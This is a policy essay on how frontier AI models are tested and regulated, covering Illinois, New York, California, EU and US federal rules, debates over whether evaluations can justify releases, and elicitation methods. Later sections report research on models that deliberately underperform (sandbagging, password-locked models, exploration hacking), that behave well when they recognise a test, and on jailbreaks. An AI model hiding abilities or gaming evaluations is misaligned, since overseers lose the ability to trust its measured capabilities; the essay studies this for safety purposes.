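Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual audit start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

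The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, bars the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's findings. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report must describe their methods, any material deviations from the law and the strength of the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

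These terms are much more precise than those of the Joint Commitment, which doesn't define "independent". But the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly requires the company to write a framework and follow it. If the framework calls for one easy biology test and the company ran it, the auditor could report full compliance without querying the model. Such an audit would be useful for catching a company that skipped its own tests, but it could miss a company whose tests are poor.

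State laws also may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration. The order repeals no law, but companies cannot be sure which duties will survive.

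### Federal testing in the United States

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the centre made further agreements with developers in 2026. These agreements give government testers access without a new law, but developers choose whether to sign them.

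The executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make the government's early access to models more regular. Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but held off because of worries about US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final order cut this to 30 days. That maximum is about 21 business days, close to what the EU Code suggests for a single evaluation.

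The agencies designing the system include the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA will administer classified benchmarks. Developers cannot accidentally train on a classified test, and the test can draw on knowledge of weapons and attacks that no company has.

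The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The public has not seen the framework, and in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not disclose details. Outsiders therefore do not know which models count as "covered", which version of a model the government tests, what score would cause concern, or what officials do about such a score.

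The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Developers have a strong reason to accept nominally voluntary tests if they know the government can force a model off the market.

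Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. It also advised developers to consider allowing for the review period in their release schedules. If companies do so routinely, a later law requiring the review would change less than it might seem.

### Proposals for federal rules

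In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

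The power over training goes beyond the three state laws and the June order. It matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI recognised when it paused some of Astra's training to secure its systems. The waiting period would also give evaluators two or three times as long as the EU Code's 20 business days, while their findings could still affect the next model. But a government would need good evidence to stop a training run, and testers would often have only an unfinished checkpoint to examine.

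Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body. Auditors lack testing standards, and industry experts could write them faster than most agencies could. However, companies that write their own standards have the same reason to keep them easy to meet as they do when writing their own frameworks. The proposal would answer the competition argument much better if every frontier developer had to join and a government had to approve the standards.

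### Objections

Regulators need skilled staff to judge evaluations, and they struggle to hire them. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act team to 200. In their statement, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they praised the AI Office's existing staff but warned that there were too few of them even to follow developments at the frontier. They cited the UK AI Security Institute as proof that a government can do better. The institute pays technical staff far more than is usual in government, approaches candidates directly, and has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

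Governments can also bring in outside experts, as the Commission may, and charge developers for oversight, as New York and Illinois will. Money does not solve the problem quickly, though, because regulators, auditors and companies all compete for the same specialists. Illinois has given the auditing industry until 2028 to grow, two years less than California's draft would have, so some early audits may be superficial.

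Secrecy is a problem even where the testers are competent. Nobody outside government can check a classified benchmark or learn whether officials ignored a bad score. Illinois lets developers redact audit reports to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and the bill's text before final passage exempts the unredacted versions from freedom-of-information requests. Defenders of secrecy can reply that detailed results on weapons would help attackers, which is why OpenAI withholds them too. That is a good reason to hide test questions and specific findings, but not to hide which models the government tests, how long testing takes and who makes the decision, since none of that would help anyone build a weapon. Illinois at least requires companies to describe what kind of information they have removed and why.

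David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford compliance teams and audits that would ruin a start-up, so they may welcome rules that keep competitors out. The state laws reduce this danger by placing their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold could become a bigger problem because it depends on computing power alone. The chapter's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its rules, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

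Capture can also be less visible, as when officials rely on companies for expertise or hope to work for them later. Checks on experts' contracts help, but they do not cover an official's career plans. Publishing the criteria for decisions would probably help more, because outsiders could notice if a regulator treated one company more leniently than another.

The EU's rules are mostly not a licensing system, although critics worry that compulsory testing amounts to one and lets officials delay any product they dislike. Developers can release models without the Commission's approval, and the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. New York and Illinois come slightly closer to licensing, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement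 covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the company does not have to pass a test.

The worry about arbitrary power over releases is better founded for the federal system, which is officially voluntary. A licensing law would normally set out what a company has to show, give officials a deadline and let the company appeal. Because the federal framework is unpublished, a developer may face pressure to delay a model without knowing what result would satisfy the government. People with this worry therefore have a reason to prefer a written law to the current system.

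| Rules | In force | Who must test | With what access | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New models since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Developer and independent evaluators, with two exceptions; the Commission may also test | "Adequate" for evaluators; up to employee-level access and weights for the Commission | The Commission, in urgent cases if the developer appears to have broken the Act |
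| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developer, under its own framework | Not set | No one, on the basis of a test |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developer, under its own framework | Not set | No one, on the basis of a test |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Developer, under its own framework; an outside auditor checks compliance | Auditor gets the materials reasonably needed; access to the model not set | No one, on the basis of a test |
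| US executive order | June 2026; framework unpublished | No one; developers may submit models to federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release; version unknown | No one under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Developer and outside testers | Evaluators inside the company | The government could block risky training |

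## The case that evaluations cannot yet justify release decisions

Sceptics doubt that today's tests are good enough to help decide whether a company may release a model, whoever runs them. Most supporters of testing by developers, independent evaluators or governments expect the results to be used this way, though they disagree about who should do the testing. In the sceptics' view, a test can show that a danger exists but not that it is absent. OpenAI's tests, for example, proved that GPT-6 Astra could break a hardened browser, while Irregular's results alone might have suggested that it could not.

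Developers accept part of this argument. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's guidance that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

### The assumptions behind a low score

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out the sceptical argument step by step in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators first list the ways a model could cause harm (threat vectors). Then they design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model keeps failing, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

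This inference holds only if the list of threats is complete. A team that tests whether a model helps with known pathogens learns nothing about a route to harm it never considered. For misuse, the team needs to think of every route human attackers could find, which may be possible with enough specialists. But a model acting on its own might notice routes that no person would.

The proxy tasks also have to be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy would also fail the real task. The biology exams Karnofsky discussed rely on this assumption. That assumption is plausible when a person depends on the model's advice, but harder to defend when the model acts autonomously, because it might achieve the same result without the skill the exam measures.

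Elicitation must also be adequate. For misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could, and the developer can give them an advantage by letting them fine-tune it or use a helpful-only version. For autonomous harm, they would have to get close to the model's true limit, because a misaligned model might use abilities its testers never found. It might also underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart did not see how anyone could currently justify assuming full elicitation in that case.

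Developers also use today's tests to judge whether they can safely train the next model. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This also assumes that the precursor is really a prerequisite, that it appears early enough for a scheduled test to catch it, and that developers can forecast how changes in data, algorithms and computing power will affect the next model. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor, but few cases are so clear. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could probably track what goes into a model, but they knew of no method for predicting the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability, and of no track record of accurate forecasts.

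### Declare and justify

They propose requiring developers to publish every assumption behind a safety claim, with reasons for believing it, and having outside experts review those reasons. Developers could leave out anything that would alert attackers to a new threat. Regulators could stop development, and some deployments, if tests found a high enough probability of danger, if the developer published no list of assumptions, or if the experts found its reasons inadequate. For high-risk systems, each assumption would have to hold with very high probability.

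The first half of this proposal would take little effort and would make reports easier to criticise. A developer that relies on a biology exam would have to explain why failing it shows that a model cannot help with a weapon, and a virologist could publicly dispute that explanation. The EU Code of Practice already includes a similar request that developers support the external validity of their tests.

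The second half is far more drastic, because Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. A regulator that applied their rule strictly would have to halt frontier development now. Someone who opposes a halt could still support compulsory declarations. But if only the declarations were required, a developer could admit that a crucial assumption was unjustified and release the model anyway.

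### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's evaluation score is a lower bound on its ability, because the model may be able to do much more than it did in testing. Safeguards must be strong enough for the ability that testers have seen, but a developer cannot determine from the score how much stronger they need to be.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it, as Barnett and Thiergart show in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). On the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in one common class. When researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% of them on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

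A score may also be a poor guide to tasks outside the test. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, testers can expect it to do about as well on other questions from that set. But attackers choose their own tasks, so they can look for one the model does well, and they may need it to succeed only once. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task isn't necessarily safe, since it might learn the missing skill from material a user puts in the prompt.

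Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on ability. This is right if an upper bound means a guarantee. But if skilled testers with a helpful-only model spend weeks on a task without success, it becomes less likely that the model can do it, as Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) grants in a footnote. However, Apollo explains that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, so they cannot say how much less likely it has become.

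### The evals gap

Apollo uses "evals gap" to mean the gap between the tests that rigorous safety claims would require and the tests that exist. In its work with governments and developers, Apollo found that both might overestimate how many good tests were available and underestimate how long new ones take to build. A single high-quality set of tests can take a small research team months to build.

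Apollo reported, based on informal conversations and not a survey, that evaluators at companies, universities and government institutes generally agreed that coverage was low and regarded existing tests as spot checks. For instance, a developer might show that its model fails at a handful of attacks on one simulated network but know little about the other attacks someone could attempt.

Even a good spot check can be hard to turn into advice. Apollo tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got results it considered noteworthy, but it struggled to give OpenAI concrete recommendations, partly because the field had few clear thresholds to compare the results with.

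Apollo expected the gap to widen. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and testers have to replace simple questions with long tasks for agents. The decisions also carry higher stakes, which gives companies more reason to dispute an unwelcome result. At least part of this forecast has come true. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the maximum that the tests reveal little about how much they have improved. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction.

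Apollo believes that more money, people and time can close the gap. Running a test is often only about a tenth of the effort, so Apollo wants funders to pay for building tests and for research into how to build them well. Apollo would gain from such funding, although that does not make its argument wrong. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think the main limits will remain, however many tests there are, as long as evaluators judge a model only by its observed behaviour. Harder tests can fix saturation, which supports Apollo's view. But evaluators would still not know whether another team with a better harness could raise the score.

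### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, let outsiders examine a developer's full argument instead of a list of scores. The section on misalignment sets out eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic put the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as the models recognising tests more often than it believed or their abilities changing suddenly with scale.

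Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not independently check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

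Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This last criticism is the most serious, because a method that would rate the risk as low for both safe and dangerous models gives readers little reason to believe the rating.

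METR soon got better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain. Independent evaluators with deep access can find out what a company knows, but that did not settle the question here because Anthropic did not know the answer either.

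### Are imperfect tests better than none?

Companies will keep releasing models while the science of testing matures, so defenders of evaluations argue that flawed tests are better than none. Barnett and Thiergart agree that developers should run them even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them. A dangerous result is conclusive and gives companies and governments a shared fact on which to base decisions, as with OpenAI's delay of Astra.

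This is a strong argument for testing and for acting on bad results, but it does not show that a good result justifies a release. A weak test can also do harm by making a developer overconfident.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the results are unclear. Barnett and Thiergart place the burden of proof on the developer, which must hold back until it can justify its claims. Karnofsky preferred to proceed with rough methods. Better tests would narrow this dispute but probably not end it, because it also depends on how bad people think a delay or a mistake would be.

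### Can safety margins make up for uncertainty?

Karnofsky's buffer is one such margin. Like Google DeepMind's alert threshold, it fails if a model gets from the warning sign to the danger between two tests. More frequent testing would make that less likely, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that the warning sign and the danger may also appear together, for instance because one advance in training produces both, and then no testing schedule is frequent enough. Similarly, thezvi was not convinced that the method behind Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2 would catch a step change in advance.

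A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only in the full evaluation before release may still be able to prevent misuse by withholding the model, provided that nobody steals the weights. But a misaligned model could do damage before that evaluation, during training or internal use.

Developers can avoid estimating the gap by assuming that the dangerous ability is present and adding the safeguards, as Anthropic did in May 2025. This leaves a better margin for error, but the release decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, which is also hard to test. In 2024 Apollo observed that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release, although developers had usually tested extensively for jailbreaks.

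### Can a safety case combine weak evidence?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It can combine test results with other evidence, so no single test has to be conclusive. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) took this approach and concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic took the same approach in its August 2026 report. To argue that it had not overlooked severe and pervasive misalignment, it cited its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it had trained the new models, and its alignment tests.

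Several sources of evidence are much stronger than one if they can fail independently, but these sources might not be independent. If Anthropic's models had learned to behave well whenever they recognised a test, the company's tests of the old and new models could all be misleading in the same way.

A written argument lets outsiders find its weak step. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review, in which it anticipated changes to the report. This kind of outside review is close to what Barnett and Thiergart recommended, except that METR has no power to halt development.

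In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is too early to focus on verifying such arguments. She works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This is difficult in practice, as the November assessment showed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

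The replies are most convincing for misuse by people with modest skills and resources. Testers can have better tools than such attackers, and developers can add safeguards early and test again before release. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but they thought the tests of 2024 fell short. The sceptical case remains strong for attacks by well-resourced states, whose experts may get more out of a model than its testers did. It is strongest for misaligned models. METR agrees that the risk from these is low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

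## How testers find out what a model can do

Supporters and critics of evaluations agree that a score is a lower bound on what a model can do. The gap between the score and the model's true ability depends largely on elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on some tasks for AI agents, the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version. A developer that promises to test every new model without specifying how much effort it will put into elicitation has left out one of the most important terms.

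Google DeepMind wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that elicitation should aim to find the score a model would reach with about as much extra work as a motivated attacker would put in. But there is always another way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no natural stopping point.

### The methods and what they cost

Rewriting the prompt requires fewer resources than any other method. Testers can clarify an ambiguous instruction or ask the model to break a task into steps. This mostly takes staff time, because someone has to read the transcripts to find out why the model failed.

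Testers who keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on particular questions can also inflate its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, tune their methods on 70–80% of the total, and leave the rest unseen until the final run.

Tools and harnesses take more engineering. A tester might give the model a command line or internet access, or have several copies of it criticise one another, as *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes. On long tasks, the harness also has to work within the model's context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary when the window fills up. OpenAI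 found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction, so a tester who didn't use it would have underestimated the model.

The best harness keeps changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company released the model alongside a new way for Codex, its coding agent, to preserve and retrieve context. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, citing the test's organisers, reports that Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments. Both scores are correct, but a reader who saw only the lower one would badly underestimate the model.

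Testers can also give a model more attempts or more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This takes little staff time but can use a lot of computing power.

A helpful-only version requires extra training, and the developer has to guard it closely. In July 2026, Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The ordinary model refused, while the helpful-only version tried but fell well short. Astra's helpful-only version scored below the ordinary one on the protein test but slightly above it on two other biology prediction tests.

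Testers without a helpful-only version have to decide how to score refusals. On OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test, Astra gave 38 correct answers, and OpenAI counted another 16 refused or incomplete ones as correct. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, according to OpenAI. Leaving out all 16 would lower Astra's adjusted score from 90% to about 86% (38 out of 44). But even that would overstate Astra's ability if the omitted questions were harder than the others.

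To fine-tune a model for a task, testers need computing power, permission to train the model and good examples of the task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, treats fine-tuning as evidence that testers tried hard enough. It also warns that poor examples can leave hidden an ability that an attacker with better examples might bring out.

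Expert help can be the most expensive method, because specialists are scarce. A virologist can write better questions than a layperson and notice when an answer is nearly right. But if the expert supplies an important idea, the result no longer shows what the model can do alone. This is why OpenAI did not let its security experts give Astra hints. Expert help would exaggerate the danger if the threshold is about novices, but a test without it would understate the danger if the threshold is about state-backed attackers. AISI therefore considers the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power of different attackers.

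### Three kinds of claim

In May 2026, OpenAI divided the claims that evaluations can support into three groups and recommended a different setup for each.

When testing claims about what a model can do under strong elicitation, testers should use the best credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have. They should report all three and explain why performance in that setup is a fair proxy for the ability being tested.

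A controlled comparison tests whether one model outperforms another under the same conditions. Testers keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness for every model or a small set chosen in advance. METR does this when it estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it retested models to keep the scores comparable.

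A claim that safeguards are robust means that they hold against an assumed attacker, so the test must match that attacker's skill and resources. Testing with a weaker attacker could make the safeguards look better than they are, and testing with an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate their weaknesses.

A score can be a fair basis for ranking models and still understate what a model can do. Suppose two models score 30% and 20% with the same harness, but the better one would reach 60% with a harness built for it. The 30% would be a poor basis for deciding that the better model is below a capability threshold, so a pledge that ties safeguards to a threshold needs tests with strong elicitation.

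OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, because users are likely to rely on Codex. This is a sensible minimum, but OpenAI also controls Codex, so testers must be free to use something better.

### How much difference the budget makes

On AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%. According to OpenAI, the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens and performance was still rising at the end, so the final result was not the highest possible.

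One of the ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model completed 10 steps, a 59% relative improvement would raise that to about 16. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

AISI and Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, looked at shorter hacking tasks too. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore improved results about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many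 extra tokens.

Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Frontier developers can easily afford this, though longer tasks and more expensive models would raise the cost.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger budgets also help outside hacking. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were given up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models used compaction and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without.

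| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
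| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software work are small partly because testers already use large budgets there. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer exception, because its scores hardly changed when its budget rose more than 600-fold.

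AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 percentage points when it learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic in hacking tests, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for laboratory advice, which may take weeks to try out.

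McFadyen and colleagues also gave a model full credit if any of its answers was correct, even when it had no way to identify the correct one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores on most benchmarks fell. Their main figures therefore show what a model can produce, but a user may not be able to recognise which answers are correct.

Newer models generally benefit more from large token budgets. AISI measured hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that keeps a small budget to make its tests comparable over time may therefore underestimate both its newest model and the rate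 of progress.

### From a success rate to a cost

OpenAI recommends that reports include the expected cost of one success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.02), for an expected cost of $2,000.

If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). At $40 per attempt, this costs $4,000, which many criminals could afford. Readers of a system card might still find a score of 2% reassuring.

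Testers can also easily miss an ability this rare. At a 2% success rate, someone who makes 60 attempts has about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of seeing no success. After 60 failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^60 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

So a tester can spend $2,400, see only failures, and still be unable to rule out that a success would cost an attacker about $820 on average. Getting the upper bound on the success rate below 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures and cost $12,000.

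All of these calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. These assumptions are often false in practice. If a model scores 2% on a set of 50 tasks, it may solve one task every time and the others never. An attacker who needs one of the other 49 would gain nothing from 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than calculated, while one whose account the developer closes after ten attempts would do worse.

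The upper bound also applies only to the setup the tester used. Sixty failures with a poor harness are weak evidence about what the model could do with a good one.

### Can testers recover a hidden ability?

Testers struggle to measure how much ability they miss because they do not know the model's true ability. Researchers have addressed this by deliberately hiding a known ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), they trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password. However, fine-tuning does not show how much a model would gain from tools or a better harness, so testers need to try those separately.

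In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a blind test. One team prepared five models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, hiding abilities in some of them. Another team had to identify which were sandbagging. It spent up to 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and the models' internal signals, and classified only one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models, and got two right.

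Training was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at showing which models had them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every locked model. Some models that had no hidden abilities improved too, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. But a tester who only wants to measure a model's capability can count any real improvement.

This result suggests that a method that needs few resources can work very well if testers have a correct answer to train on. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not work. Testers can easily provide the answer to an exam question, but they may have no example for a task that no person has completed, such as attacking a system through an undiscovered flaw. Taylor and colleagues also caution that abilities locked with a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for its own reasons.

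Two later studies found more resistance. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), models trained to underperform withstood an attempt to bring out their abilities through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), models kept withholding what they knew under repeated prompting and some kinds of further training. Researchers had trained the models in both studies to behave this way, so the results do not show that ordinary models do. Even so, they mean that a developer cannot treat failed fine-tuning as proof that an ability is absent.

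### Which methods developers report

In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on elicitation in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. That November, the Future of Life Institute compared the methods that eight developers reported for their models. The table combines the institute's findings with OpenAI's later system card for Astra.

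| Model and date of system card | Prompts, tools and harness | Attempts and budget | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, August 2025 | Tools in hacking tests; better prompts and harnesses "where relevant" | 12 attempts at hacking challenges | Used, but the card does not say in which tests |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Tools in weapons and hacking tests; revised prompts in weapons tests | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; 5 attempts at long virology tasks | Used in weapons tests |
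| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Harnesses in hacking, AI research and alignment tests; better prompts in weapons and hacking tests | 10–50 attempts in hacking tests; 45-minute and 2-hour runs in AI research tests | Not listed |
| Meta: Llama 4; xAI: Grok 4; DeepSeek: R1; Z.ai: GLM-4.6; Alibaba: Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Codex with up to 64 subagents on real software | 4 or 5 attempts on two hacking benchmarks; up to 41 hours on a browser | Used in the tests for the Critical biology threshold |

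Meta is on METR's list but reported no elicitation methods for Llama 4. It may have used some, but readers cannot check.

Astra's card is more specific than GPT-5's about where OpenAI used each method. Anthropic has continued to report results for helpful-only versions, including in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1. The number of attempts is a poor guide to effort, so the table cannot show which developer tried hardest. Twelve short attempts with a basic harness may reveal less of a model's ability than one long run with a good harness. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how far Astra's true ability might exceed its results.

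### What a pledge on elicitation would need to specify

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice already have to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. A voluntary pledge could be more precise by specifying the methods, the budget, the stopping rule and the safety margin.

A developer could promise to use a helpful-only version of the model for any test that the ordinary model might refuse, to fine-tune where good examples exist, and to use a harness at least as good as the one in its own products. A pledge that named a particular harness would soon be out of date. The developer should also record the setups it tried and abandoned, as the International Network recommends, so that a reviewer can see whether it gave up too early.

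A developer should base its testing budget on the attacker it is worried about. If that is a criminal with $10,000, the developer could spend at least that much on each important task. It should also report the number of tokens and attempts, because prices fall and the same attacker may be able to afford more of both next year.

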